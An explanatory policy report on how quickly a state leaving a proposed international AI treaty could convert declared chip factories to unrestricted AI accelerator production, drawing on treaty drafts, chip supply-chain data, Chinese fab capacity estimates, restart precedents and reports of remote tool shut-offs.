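# How fast a state could turn declared chip factories to unrestricted AI chip production after leaving a treaty

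## What does breakout from declared chip factories mean?

Developers train the most capable AI systems on many thousands of specialised chips working together, and only a handful of companies can make those chips. Several proposals for an international AI treaty would therefore have states report their chip factories and large data centres to a treaty body, open them to monitoring, and keep using them within agreed limits. A declared facility is any factory, store or data centre that a state has reported and opened to monitoring.

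Breakout occurs when a state openly leaves or disregards such a treaty and uses the capacity that the treaty had limited. The term has long been used in nuclear arms control. Chip factories raise the same concern because their buildings, machines and trained staff would remain after inspectors leave. Other governments would have only until the breakout is complete to respond with sanctions or sabotage, or by abandoning the treaty themselves.

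No treaty of this kind is in force. Any such treaty would need the participation of the United States and China, which agreed in September 2026 to hold a dialogue on AI and open a channel for serious incidents (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). In November, their presidents agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (AsiaOne, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Neither report mentions a limit on making chips.

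Treaty drafts exist. For example, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) wrote a full treaty text with commentary in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian research organisation that wants to halt work towards AI much smarter than humans, and they concede that the political will for their treaty does not yet exist.

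### Making an AI accelerator

An AI accelerator is a chip built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. Engineers design and check its circuits with electronic design automation (EDA) software, for which *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) names three suppliers: Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA. A factory that makes chips on silicon wafers is a fab, and a fab that makes chips designed by others is a foundry. The engineers must also know where the chip will be made, because each foundry gives its customers a process design kit (PDK), the files of rules and models that a design must follow on one of its process nodes. A process node is a generation of chipmaking technology, named for a nominal size such as 7 nm or 3 nm. NVIDIA, an American company, designs the vast majority of AI accelerators but owns no fab that could make them.

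Tape-out is the handover of the finished chip design. A mask shop then uses the design to make the mask set, the patterned plates used to print the chip layer by layer. The leading foundries make most of their own advanced masks.

Wafer processing comes next and takes months. The fab lays a thin film on the wafer, coats it with a light-sensitive material, projects a mask's pattern onto it, etches the pattern in, and repeats the cycle for dozens of layers. Two kinds of machine print the finest patterns. Deep-ultraviolet (DUV) immersion machines use 193 nm light, shone through a film of water to sharpen the image. When a layer's lines are too fine for one exposure, the fab splits the layer over several, and each extra exposure adds time and chances for error. Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5 nm light and can print many of those layers in a single exposure. Only the Dutch company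 ASML makes EUV machines.

Yield is the share of chips on a wafer that work, and good yield at the newest nodes is rare. According to Scher and colleagues, TSMC of Taiwan has about 90 percent of the market for the most advanced logic chips, which are the main processors in accelerators. In 2025 most AI chips came from one family of TSMC nodes, which perhaps two or three plants could run. The other notable foundries are Samsung in South Korea, Intel in the United States and SMIC in China.

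Other fabs make the high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked memory chips placed beside the accelerator. Without it, the accelerator would spend much of its time waiting for data. HBM is produced by SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. Advanced packaging then joins the processor and its memory on one base with very dense wiring. TSMC also leads in advanced packaging, and according to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), there is no current alternative at comparable scale or yield.

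Testing before and after packaging removes defective chips, using machines largely from Advantest in Japan and Teradyne in the United States. Finally, server makers, many of them Taiwanese contract manufacturers such as Foxconn and Quanta, mount the accelerators on boards and add networking, power and cooling.

Few industries are as concentrated as AI chip production. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) compares its supply chain with the goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting states, controls because they could serve a weapons programme. Each of those goods has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI chip chain have one to three. A treaty body therefore has few places to watch, and a state that left the treaty on its own would probably lack some steps at home. China has gone furthest towards building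 its own chain. In the AsiaOne report, Bessent said in November 2026 that Chinese buyers were ordering few of the NVIDIA chips open to them while they built up domestic supply, and judged them "probably many years behind". Bessent speaks for the rival government, so his judgement deserves some caution.

### Why the drafts monitor production

Of the eight proposals for international AI agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, six would track chip production, three would inspect fabs, and two would cap the number of chips made. Proposals to end production outright are less common, for reasons the MIRI draft illustrates.

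Article VI of the treaty requires monitoring of every stage of AI chip production, from the fabrication of processors and high-bandwidth memory through testing and packaging to assembly, so that inspectors can track each new AI chip until it is in a declared data centre. A facility that cannot support this tracking must stop production until it can. If an owner closes a fab or converts it to other work, the treaty body oversees the change and stops monitoring the site once it is satisfied. The two founding powers, the United States and China, may also limit total yearly output, and the article gives "rapid breakout" as the reason.

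Scher and colleagues give four reasons for this arrangement. People could keep using today's AI services, which need replacement chips as old ones wear out. States would have a reason to join, because members could make and own chips, while states outside the treaty could expect to be refused if they tried to buy chips or the machines that make them. The supply chain is narrow enough to monitor. Finally, a ban would still require inspections to check that each fab had closed or was making only other kinds of chips.

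The treaty's drafters acknowledge that leaving fabs in place shortens the time a country would need to resume AI chip production. If the world had instead dismantled its AI chips and the supply chain behind them, they write, a country might need "a decade or more" to rebuild the infrastructure. They are especially worried that a state might join, build up a chip supply chain as a member in good standing, and then withdraw. Because a fab can produce AI chips for many years, while each chip is useful for only a few, the draft restricts chipmaking equipment more tightly than chips. Members may normally sell chips to one another, but a transfer of AI chipmaking equipment needs the agreement of both founding powers, who must weigh the risk that the buyer will leave the treaty.

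This rule has a weakness because the draft lets members trade equipment for making advanced chips that are not AI chips. The draft acknowledges that some of the same processes produce both AI and smartphone chips, so a lithography machine bought for phone processors could later make AI accelerators. How much that matters would depend on which machines count under an annex that has not yet been written.

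*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025), an earlier paper from the same institute, describes a stricter option, a moratorium on new AI chips everywhere. Rivals could check compliance themselves if fabs shut down entirely, since satellite images and electricity use show whether a fab is running. These methods would not show which chips a running fab was making, so a moratorium that still allowed chips for phones and cars would require inspectors inside the fabs. Breakout would also remain possible, because a state could try to restart AI chip production at a fab that had stopped it.

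### Open breakout, cheating and secret fabs

A state that wants more chips than a treaty allows could stay in the treaty, keep the inspectors, and cheat at a declared site by making more chips than it reports, secretly removing some, or making an unapproved design. To counter this, Barnett and colleagues list inspections, output ceilings and a rule that fabs make only authorised designs. The state could instead build a secret fab. Koopmanschap and Barten think a covert fab could not produce frontier AI chips today because it would have to be too large and too complex, though they expect this barrier to weaken if the amount of computing needed for dangerous AI keeps falling. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) describes a similar division in nuclear inspections, where inspectors check a state's declared accounts of nuclear material at known sites and look for undeclared facilities as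 a separate task.

In open breakout, the state announces that it is leaving the treaty or simply shuts the inspectors out, so there is nothing to detect. This is the only one of the three whose speed is discussed below. Scher and colleagues say that their methods for catching covert violations do not prevent overt ones, for which they rely on export controls and enforcement. In a separate post, the MIRI Technical Governance Team calls states that want to leave an "outsized risk" because the treaty's members would hold most of the world's AI hardware.

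### Starting and stopping the clock

Breakout time is the time from the end of restrictions to a stated result. Restrictions end on the first day the state is free of its treaty obligations or, if it never formally withdraws, on the first day it openly stops honouring them. Breakout time therefore excludes any notice period, which is the time a treaty requires between announcing withdrawal and being free of its obligations. A state that prepared well during the notice period could have a short breakout time even though it gave long warning.

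In this report, breakout is complete when the state has a working AI training cluster built from newly made chips. Scher and colleagues instead measure breakout time from when a group starts trying to create a superintelligence until it succeeds, so their measure covers existing chips and better algorithms as well as factories. Their estimate of a "decade or more" is for a world without chips or chip factories, so it is of little use for estimating how quickly a state that still has both could break out.

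Breakout time would be much shorter if it were measured to an earlier milestone. If breakout ended when the first wafer was started, a fab already operating could break out in a day, because it would only have to load a wafer. The first complete accelerator would come months later, after the wafer had gone through every layer and the state had obtained masks, memory and packaging, but a single accelerator could not train a significant AI model.

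An estimate of when a state could have a new AI cluster means little unless it specifies the cluster's size. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 of NVIDIA's H100 accelerators, a model from 2022, would take two years to perform 10²⁴ operations, the largest training run their draft permits. At the same efficiency, 1,000 of them would take about twelve days and 100,000 would take under three hours. In four months, the 100,000 would perform roughly 10²⁷ operations, a thousand times the limit. These are best cases, because real clusters lose some efficiency as they grow. A state might therefore have a cluster big enough to exceed the old limit long before it had one that could compete with the leading developers.

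Building data centres for the chips also takes time. According to Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took around four months, and the fastest planned at gigawatt scale would take twelve. This need not add to the time spent making chips, because the state could build data centres while its wafers were in the fab, or install the new chips in data centres it had already declared.

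### Four starting conditions

How far a fab has to go depends on what it was doing on the day of exit. Four starting conditions cover the main possibilities, and each could arise under the drafts just described:

- Making AI chips under monitoring. The fab has a current accelerator design, the masks for it, and staff who make it every day. Breakout means ignoring the output limit and sending the chips wherever the state likes.
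- Making other chips. The fab is running, perhaps on the same node, but its masks and customers are for phones, cars or networking gear. It lacks an accelerator design, and the state must find HBM and packaging to go with it.
- Idled. Production has stopped, as it would under a moratorium or at a site that inspectors could not track. The tools stand where they stood, but someone has to restart and recalibrate them, and the staff may have gone elsewhere.
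- Tools in storage. The owner has taken the machines out of the fab. They need a clean building, installation and testing before they can process anything.

One country may well have fabs in more than one of these conditions. The treaty largely determines which conditions those are, so negotiators who choose between monitoring and a moratorium are also choosing the condition fabs would be in when a later breakout began.

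The state that leaves could be one of the two founding powers, the United States or China, or a smaller chipmaking state such as South Korea or Taiwan. The United States has the leading chip designer, a maker of HBM and Intel's fabs, but relies on Taiwan for most advanced processors and their packaging, and on the Netherlands for EUV machines. China has SMIC and a growing domestic supply chain, but export controls have kept it from getting EUV machines. South Korea makes both processors and HBM. Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, but its legal position is awkward. It is not a party to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty but regards itself as bound by it and admits inspectors, and Scher and colleagues suggest that it do the same with this treaty. Taiwan might then break out by ending its commitment to follow the treaty, without having to withdraw, because it would never have joined.

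## What could a withdrawing state put to use at once?

### AI chips already in data centres

A state that left the treaty could start with the AI chips it already had, without waiting for a fab to make more. The version of the MIRI draft on the website of the book If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies lets large data centres keep their chips under private ownership, while inspectors confirm that the owners run only permitted work, such as older AI models. When the inspectors left, the chips would still be there, along with their power, cooling and networks. Engineers might have to rearrange data centres that had been running models for users rather than training them, but that would probably take only weeks.

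The treaty's rules could help a withdrawing state, because owners of small groups of chips may have to move them into larger, monitored data centres. The state might therefore leave with its chips more concentrated than when it joined. But its rivals would know where the chips were, which the drafters point out makes them easier to destroy. Scher and colleagues accept that existing chips could make breakout too fast for others to stop, but they are optimistic that strong verification and the political will to enforce the treaty would be enough.

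Estimates of a country's chip stock are usually given in H100-equivalents, the number of NVIDIA H100s with the same computing power. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China through 2025, roughly a third of the country's total, which implies a total of about 2 million. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates 2.8 million, with a range of 1.8 to 4.8 million, but includes chips abroad that Chinese companies rent over the internet. A withdrawing state could not seize the rented chips, and their owners could cut off access the same day.

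China's two million chips are plenty for a first training run. As calculated above, 100,000 H100s, a twentieth of that stock, could exceed the MIRI draft's limit a thousandfold in four months. Gathering the chips in one place is harder. Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala (2024) reported in *Fab Whack-A-Mole* that the largest known Chinese clusters were a third the size of the largest American ones, although China had enough chips to build the world's biggest if it concentrated them. The United States would start from a much stronger position. In May 2025 it had about three-quarters of the world's AI cluster performance, against 15 percent for China, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware.

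### Why the fabs still matter

Existing chips do not count towards breakout as defined here, but they are the baseline for judging what a fab adds. A state with a large stock of chips and no fabs could train a dangerous model soon after leaving, but it would then fall behind quickly.

The world's stock of AI computing power tripled during 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate, so about two-thirds of the stock at the end of that year was less than a year old. If a state made and bought no chips during such a year, its share of the world total would fall by two-thirds. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that the computing power of newly sold AI chips was doubling every nine months. A treaty that capped production would slow this growth while it lasted, but other states would have good reason to lift their own limits once one state left.

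How much the fabs matter depends on which state withdraws. Epoch AI expects Huawei, the leading Chinese designer of AI chips, to produce about 880,000 H100-equivalents in 2026. At that rate, Huawei would need more than two years to match the 2 million already in China. Other Chinese designers add to the total, but for the first year or two after leaving, China would depend mainly on the chips it already had. By contrast, a state that controlled the fabs making NVIDIA's chips could match the world's existing stock in about a year. Epoch AI expects NVIDIA to produce 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026, and ChinaTalk puts the total made by the leading designers before then at 20 million.

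### Advanced fabs outside China

Chipmakers rarely publish their capacity by node, so comparisons between countries are rough. The usual measure is wafers per month. A standard wafer is a silicon disc 300 mm across.

Taiwan has by far the most capacity that could be put to use at once. TSMC processes about 1.3 million wafers a month across all its nodes, according to heise online's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production*. Very few of those wafers become AI accelerators. Epoch AI expects NVIDIA to produce 5.9 million accelerators in 2026. Most of its current models carry two processor dies (single pieces of silicon cut from the wafer), each close to the largest size a lithography machine can print, about 850 mm². Roughly 60 of these dies fit on a wafer, so NVIDIA's output for the year would take about 16,000 wafers a month if every die worked, and about 23,000 if 70 percent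 did.

Even the higher figure is less than 2 percent of TSMC's total. AI chips' share of the capacity that could make them is larger, because most of the 1.3 million wafers go through older lines that could not make a competitive accelerator, and because NVIDIA is not the only customer. Broadcom, which supplies Google's accelerators, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026. But phone and computer processors take up much of TSMC's newest capacity, and a government that wanted more AI chips could reassign that capacity.

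South Korea and the United States come next. In early 2023, SemiAnalysis' *The Gaps In The New China Lithography Restrictions* estimated that Samsung and Intel together offered outside customers less than roughly 100,000 wafers a month at 7 nm or better. Since then, Samsung has begun making 2 nm chips in South Korea, and Intel has begun selling laptop processors made in the United States on its newer 18A node. Most of the advanced lines in these two countries make processors for phones, laptops and servers, so they would begin a breakout in the second of the four starting conditions. The main exception is TSMC's first fab in Arizona, which makes 4 nm chips and whose customers include NVIDIA.

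Japan is a leading supplier of chipmaking tools and materials, but if it left a treaty today, it would have little advanced logic capacity to convert to AI chip production. TSMC's plant in Kumamoto makes chips at 12 nm and above, and Rapidus, which the Japanese government backs, plans to begin volume production at 2 nm in 2027.

### How much can China make?

China is the hardest case to measure, partly because export controls give its chipmakers a reason to say little. An executive with direct knowledge of SMIC, the country's leading foundry, told Nikkei Asia that the company does not describe any of its facilities as "advanced" (*China aims for fivefold increase in advanced chip output*). Estimates come from Nikkei Asia's sources, the research firm SemiAnalysis, the bank UBS (reported by Tom's Hardware), and the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American think tank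 (reported in Wccftech's *China's Huawei Can Make ~750,000 Advanced AI Chips Despite US Sanctions*).

| Origin of the figure | What it counts | Wafers per month |
|---|---|---|
| Nikkei Asia's sources, around the start of 2026 | China's output of relatively advanced chips | under 20,000 |
| UBS | China's capacity at 28 nm and below | 30,000 to 50,000 |
| CSIS's industry sources | SMIC's target for 7 nm by the end of 2025 | 50,000 |
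| SemiAnalysis forecast | SMIC's capacity at 7 nm and below | 45,000 at the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 |

The estimates differ partly because they mix output, capacity and targets. That doesn't explain the whole gap, because the UBS range includes several older nodes, which leaves far fewer than 50,000 wafers at 7 nm. The lower figures look safer for 2026, but growth could quickly make them outdated. Nikkei Asia's sources described a national aim of 100,000 wafers a month within one to two years, though an executive at a foreign toolmaker that supplies SMIC doubted that the company could expand that fast under equipment restrictions. Hua Hong, China's second-largest foundry, has also begun 7 nm production, and heise online reported that it would reach several thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026.

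SMIC makes its most advanced chips on three successive versions of its 7 nm process, called N+1, N+2 and N+3. For *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, Ahmad and Wagner (2026) took apart a Huawei phone processor, the Kirin 9030, to study the newest version. They found that N+3 packs transistors about as densely as TSMC's N6, an older node in the 7 nm class. SMIC reaches this density by using many DUV exposures instead of EUV, which makes the process more complex and harder to control. The TSMC node that NVIDIA uses for its newest accelerators is twice as dense as N+3, according to Epoch AI's figures.

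### Can N+3 make data-centre chips?

TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (March 2026) concluded that SMIC's N+3 process would not be viable for data center AI chips. The firm had taken apart the Kirin 9030 and accepted that SMIC could make a production-quality phone chip. But it argued that accelerators are much larger, and that a new process relying on DUV alone would yield too few working ones.

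Simple arithmetic shows why size matters so much. If defects fall at random on a wafer, the share of dies that escape them shrinks exponentially with die area:

yield = e^(−D × A)

where D is the number of defects per unit of area and A is the area of the die. The Kirin 9030 measures about 140 mm². Suppose that 70 percent of these phone chips work (SMIC publishes no figure, so this is only an illustration). At the same defect rate, 36 percent of 400 mm² dies would work, 18 percent of 665 mm² dies, and about 11 percent of dies at the 850 mm² maximum.

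Huawei's main accelerator of 2025, the Ascend 910C, had two processor dies of about 665 mm² each. Its successor, the Ascend 950, has two of about 400 mm². Epoch AI thinks Huawei shrank the dies to raise yield as it came to depend more on SMIC. At the illustrative defect rate, a wafer gives about 15 working dies of the larger size or 52 of the smaller. Each accelerator then has less silicon to compute with, but each wafer supplies roughly twice as much working silicon. This formula leaves out the flawed dies that chip designers can save by switching off the damaged parts.

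Later evidence therefore weakens the TechInsights judgement but does not entirely overturn it. Epoch AI and Nikkei Asia both report that Huawei's latest Ascend chips use N+3, and Epoch AI says that the first version of the Ascend 950 was in mass production in early 2026. TechInsights later considered, in *The $100 Billion Question* (2026), whether more wafers, smaller dies and advanced packaging could make up for SMIC's weaker process. N+3 remains a poor choice for very large dies, and the Ascend 950 has only about half the arithmetic performance of an H100 at the same precision. That may be good enough for a state in a hurry, which could build a larger cluster and accept the extra cost and electricity use.

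Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026, of which about 1.07 million will be versions of the Ascend 950. A wafer holds about 143 Ascend 950 dies. At the 20 percent yield that Wccftech gives for SMIC's 7 nm process, Huawei would need about 6,000 wafers a month for its Ascend 950s. That is well below the lowest estimate of Chinese capacity, which is consistent with Epoch AI's finding that high-bandwidth memory, rather than processors, limits Huawei.

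Chinese industry reporting gives more weight to fab capacity. Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, consider that capacity a more immediate constraint than chip design. According to TMTPost's July 2026 article *华为43%，寒武11%*, Huawei takes 43 percent of SMIC's advanced capacity in 2026 and Cambricon, another AI chip designer, takes 11 percent. If total capacity were 20,000 wafers a month, Huawei would get about 8,600 for both its phones and its accelerators. Memory may limit Huawei more than wafer supply does, while its smaller rivals may struggle to get wafers at all.

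### Scanners and stored tools

Chinese fabs may be able to make more wafers than they do now, and their stock of lithography machines suggests how many more. *Lithography War* (@lithos_graphein, 2026) estimated in November 2026 that China had about 350 advanced immersion scanners in operation, worth more than $25 billion. Scanners are the lithography machines that project the mask's pattern onto the wafer. The author writes under a pseudonym, reports 30 years in lithography, and is arguing against a US bill that would ban sales of these machines to China and stop their servicing. The figure is best read as an informed estimate. It doesn't show which fabs have the machines, and some certainly belong to memory makers.

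SemiAnalysis estimated in 2023 that SMIC alone, which already had more than a hundred DUV machines, could reach well over 100,000 wafers a month at 7 nm by reorganising them. Three years later, the company seems to be far below that. Lithography is only part of the reason, because a 7 nm line also needs matching etching, deposition and inspection machines, and engineers who know how to run the process. SMIC also had paying customers for its older chips. A government could disregard those customers during a breakout, but it would still need the missing tools.

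Fabs can also improve the scanners they have. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese fabs are reportedly upgrading older ASML DUV lithography chipmaking machines*, independent engineers have helped Chinese fabs fit second-hand wafer stages, sensors and optical parts to machines designed for older nodes. Better stages and sensors align successive exposures more accurately, which matters most when a single layer needs several exposures. A treaty annex that listed scanners by model name could therefore understate what some of them can do.

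Much less is known about machines that have never been installed. Patel and colleagues warned in 2024 that a buyer could have tools delivered to a warehouse and later move them into any fab, whatever it had told the supplier. They estimated that a network of fabs linked to Huawei would spend $7.3 billion on foreign chipmaking equipment that year, up from almost nothing in 2022, making it the world's fourth-largest buyer. CSIS's industry sources said that two companies had similarly bought tools that they said were for older chips and then passed them to SMIC. None of these accounts gives the number of machines in storage. This is a problem for treaty negotiators because inspectors cannot check a declaration of stored tools against an unknown total.

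### A line already making AI chips

A fab that was already making accelerators under monitoring would finish more good wafers on the day the state withdrew. It would also hold many unfinished ones, because each wafer takes months to process. A fab that starts 20,000 wafers a month and takes three months to process each one holds about 60,000 at any time. The treaty body would have recorded these wafers, but after withdrawing, the state could send them wherever it liked.

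Raising output would take longer. If the treaty had capped production, the fab might have unused machines and could start extra wafers at once, but these would be finished only after the full processing time. Or it might already be using those machines to make other products. SMIC used 93.7 percent of its total capacity in the second quarter of 2026, according to *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026), so it would currently have to make fewer other products to make many more accelerators.

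### Switching from phone chips to accelerators

SMIC already makes both the Kirin 9030 phone chip and the latest Ascend AI chips on its N+3 process, so switching from phone chips to AI chips is already known to be possible there.

When a line switches products on the same node, it keeps largely the same machines, chemicals and sequence of steps. Engineers change the mask set, adjust the focus and exposure for each new mask, rewrite the inspection and test programs, and sometimes alter the number of wiring layers. They usually run a small batch first to catch mistakes. If the state already had a finished design and its masks, the first good wafer would follow about one processing cycle later. Without a design, the wait could be far longer, as discussed in a later section. The larger dies would also lower yield, as in the example above.

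Foundries routinely move capacity between products. SMIC's co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, attributed part of its growth in the second quarter of 2026 to surging demand for AI-related chips, and Gasgoo's *SMIC Q2 China Revenue Surges 22%!* (2026) took sales gains in all five of SMIC's markets as a sign that moving capacity to products in short supply was working. Ma's *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (2026) reported that Zhao said in November that SMIC had again adjusted its allocation as Chinese demand grew faster than the rest. These statements show that a foundry can change its product mix within a quarter or two. They are weaker evidence about accelerators, because the AI-related products Zhao named were mainly power, memory and controller chips, which use older nodes.

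Central and local authorities in China already help decide how much advanced capacity each chip designer gets, according to Nikkei Asia's sources, so the government would not need a new system to direct such a switch. If they gave all of it to the Ascend 950, even the most cautious capacity estimate of 20,000 wafers a month and a poor yield of 20 percent would provide enough processor dies for about 290,000 accelerators a month, or more than 3 million a year. That is over twice Huawei's total for 2026. Huawei could not find enough high-bandwidth memory for nearly that many, so the extra dies would accumulate unless it used slower memory, as it already does in one version of the chip.

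Moving a line to a different node is a much bigger job. TSMC has told investors that it converts some 5 nm capacity to 3 nm, which it can do because the two nodes use mostly the same tools. A fab that makes 28 nm chips may have suitable immersion scanners, but it would need extra equipment and a process that its staff had never run. Hua Hong, the closest example, previously concentrated on older chips. Despite technical help from Huawei and strong government support, it expects to make only a few thousand 7 nm wafers a month by the end of 2026. SMIC shipped its N+1 process in 2022, N+2 in 2023 and N+3 in 2025. A state in a hurry would therefore do better to fill its existing advanced lines than to convert older ones, at least for the first year.

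### Restarting an idle line

No chipmaker has had to restart an advanced fab that a treaty had closed for years. The best evidence on restarts comes from accidents, which stopped fabs without warning but usually for only a few weeks.

On 19 March 2021, a fire destroyed machines in a clean room at the Naka plant of Renesas, a Japanese maker of chips for cars. Renesas restarted production there after 29 days and returned to its earlier output after 97 days. The March 2011 earthquake had damaged the same plant more severely, and it took nearly three months to resume partial production and about half a year to recover fully. Samsung's plant in Austin, Texas, shut down in February 2021 when a winter storm left the city short of electricity, and it needed roughly six weeks to return to normal.

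Restarting a fab is slow even after an orderly stop. The fab has to restore clean air and pure water, bring each machine back within tolerance, run test wafers, and discard many of the wafers that were half-finished when it stopped. Output then climbs gradually as more machines pass their checks. On this evidence, a line idle for a short time could start wafers again after one to three months and reach full output after two to six months. The first finished wafers would come one processing cycle after wafer starts resume.

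These cases are optimistic for a withdrawing state for three reasons. Renesas and Samsung kept their staff, who knew the lines and went straight back to work, whereas a fab closed for years might have lost most of them. Both companies could also call on their suppliers, and Renesas's customers in the car industry sent people to help at Naka in 2011. A state that had just broken a treaty might get no help from foreign toolmakers. Finally, both plants made chips several generations behind the newest, and processes with finer patterns tolerate less drift in the machines.

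One difference in the state's favour is that a treaty shutdown would be planned, so the owner could drain chemicals, seal the machines and keep the clean room running at low power. Restart time would depend heavily on whether the treaty allowed this. A fab that maintained its tools and kept a skeleton crew might restart about as fast as Samsung's did. One that had switched everything off and sent its engineers away would be closer to the next case.

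### Installing tools from storage

A tool stored in a warehouse needs a clean room with a vibration-proof floor and supplies of power, gases and water before it can be used. Technicians have to reassemble, align and connect it, and then process engineers must show that it gives the same results as the neighbouring tools. When a whole fab is being set up, these jobs overlap, but the machines that take longest to get ready delay the production line.

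TSMC's recent plants abroad give a rough range for how long it takes to equip a fab and begin volume production. Its plant in Kumamoto opened in February 2024 and began volume production that December, using mature processes that TSMC had run for years. Its first fab in Arizona received its first tools in December 2022 but didn't reach volume production of 4 nm chips until late 2024, after delays that TSMC blamed partly on a shortage of skilled workers to install equipment. Both had finished or nearly finished buildings, a process copied from Taiwan, and full support from toolmakers. A withdrawing state filling an empty building with stored machines would probably need at least a year, and closer to two for an advanced node.

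A withdrawing state could put stored tools to use sooner by adding them to a working fab, where the clean room, process and staff would be in place and each new machine could be compared with an identical one already running there. A dozen extra scanners or etching machines at the slowest steps might raise the whole line's output within months, so stored tools are a bigger breakout risk near a working fab than in a remote warehouse. Patel and colleagues described two SMIC fabs joined by an overhead track that carries wafers between them. One was under US restrictions, but the other could still import tools for older chips, so machines installed in the second could process wafers from the first without being moved.

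## Can toolmakers switch the machines off from abroad?

A withdrawing state could lose much of its chipmaking capacity overnight if toolmakers could stop their machines from abroad. The best-known evidence that such remote disablement is possible comes from anonymous sources and concerns one company, ASML.

### The 2024 report on EUV machines

Bloomberg reported in May 2024 that ASML and TSMC both had ways to disable the most advanced chipmaking machines if China invaded Taiwan. According to Bloomberg's sources, US officials had privately raised the danger of an invasion with the Dutch and Taiwanese governments. When Dutch officials then met ASML, the company assured them it could disable the machines remotely. The Netherlands had also run simulations of an invasion to judge the risks.

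The sources attributed the remote shut-off to ASML alone, and only for its EUV machines. It is less clear what TSMC could do. Mark Liu, its chairman at the time, had told CNN that an invasion would leave TSMC's factory "non-operable", but did not explain how. ASML, TSMC and the Dutch trade ministry declined to comment to Bloomberg. ASML also refused to discuss a "kill switch" with The Register, though it confirmed that its machines need a lot of maintenance.

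Some retellings changed or added to Bloomberg's report. Data Center Dynamics wrote that ASML had installed a kill switch and had run the invasion simulations itself, while heise online's *In case China invades Taiwan* said that ASML had reassured the US government rather than the Dutch. Bloomberg's sources described an ability to disable the machines remotely, but did not mention a special device or a test on a working machine. ASML also had a motive to sound reassuring, since a worried government might have restricted its sales. The claim is plausible but remains an unconfirmed account of a private conversation.

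TSMC and the Taiwanese government would want the machines to stop if China invaded Taiwan, but if Taiwan itself left a treaty, its government would want them to keep running. The engineers who knew the machines best would probably be working for that government.

### Commands, permissions and damage

ASML states on its website that embedded software, the programs built into a machine, "steers and controls" all of its lithography systems (TNW, *Chip wars*, 2024). Toolmakers also update this software and can diagnose faults remotely. Bloomberg's sources said that ASML could force a shut-off as part of this regular servicing and updating. They gave no technical details, so these have to be inferred from how such controls generally work.

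The vendor's simplest option is to send a stop command that halts the machine. This would probably fail if the state had already cut the network link and sent the vendor's engineers home. If the command did get through, the machine would be undamaged but idle until someone restarted it. The vendor could presumably restart it quickly, so other governments could offer to switch the machines back on if the state returned to the treaty. Nobody has published an estimate of how long the state would need to restart them without the vendor.

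A vendor could instead make the machine require a permission that expires unless the vendor renews it at fixed intervals. If the state cut the link, the machine would still stop when the last permission ran out. But if each permission lasted 90 days and the vendor renewed one the day before the state left, the fab could run normally for almost three months. A shorter interval would reduce this delay, but a fault at the vendor could then halt a compliant fab. Customers who pay more than €200 million for an EUV machine would probably object. Bloomberg's sources did not describe any permission of this kind.

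Physical damage to the machines would last longest, because the state would need replacement parts from ASML. It would also be the hardest to cause from abroad, since it would normally take someone inside the fab or a military attack. Other governments could not offer to reverse the damage in exchange for the state rejoining the treaty.

Governments can also act through export licences, though more slowly. A Dutch minister told parliament in 2024, in an answer published by Officiële bekendmakingen, that the licence requirement for controlled lithography machines extends to the specially designed parts, software and technology used to service them. Since 7 September 2024, the requirement has also covered some older machines. The Netherlands could end ASML's support for many DUV machines by refusing licences. Each machine would keep running until it needed something ASML could no longer send.

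### Wafers already in the fab

If its EUV machines stopped, a fab could still finish any wafer that had passed its last EUV layer. These machines print the finest patterns, which form the transistors and the lowest layers of wiring, so most EUV steps come in the earlier part of the process.

The fab in the earlier example starts 20,000 wafers a month and holds 60,000 unfinished ones. If the last EUV layer came halfway through processing, about 30,000 of those would already be past it, and the fab could finish them after the shut-off. At 70 percent yield, they would provide enough chips for more than 600,000 accelerators with two large dies each, if the state could find enough memory and packaging. Only Taiwan makes accelerators on anything like this scale, but a fab a tenth the size would have enough for about 60,000.

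A shut-off would therefore be least effective against a fab that was already making AI chips under monitoring. A fab that had been making phone processors would have only phone processors on its unfinished wafers, and it could not start making AI chips until its EUV machines were running again.

### DUV machines in China

The reported shut-off would have no effect on Chinese fabs, which rely on DUV machines. It matters for Taiwan, South Korea and the United States, whose most advanced fabs use EUV. In South Korea it could also halt memory production, because chipmakers use EUV for the most advanced memory chips as well as for processors.

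Bloomberg's sources did not make this claim about DUV machines. A shut-off is conceivable because those machines also run ASML's embedded software, but that software does not necessarily let ASML stop them from the Netherlands.

ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, discussed a related question at an event held by the news outlet Semafor in November 2026, when the US Congress was considering the MATCH Act, a bill that would restrict both selling DUV immersion machines to China and servicing them. According to 王 (2026), in *光刻机巨头：就算我们切断维护服务，中国晶圆厂仍能正常运转*, Fouquet said that machines in Chinese fabs would not necessarily stop if ASML withdrew its service. He predicted that others would immediately step in to maintain them, and that ASML would merely lose "control" of them. He said this had already happened to some other toolmakers, whose former customers were still running normally.

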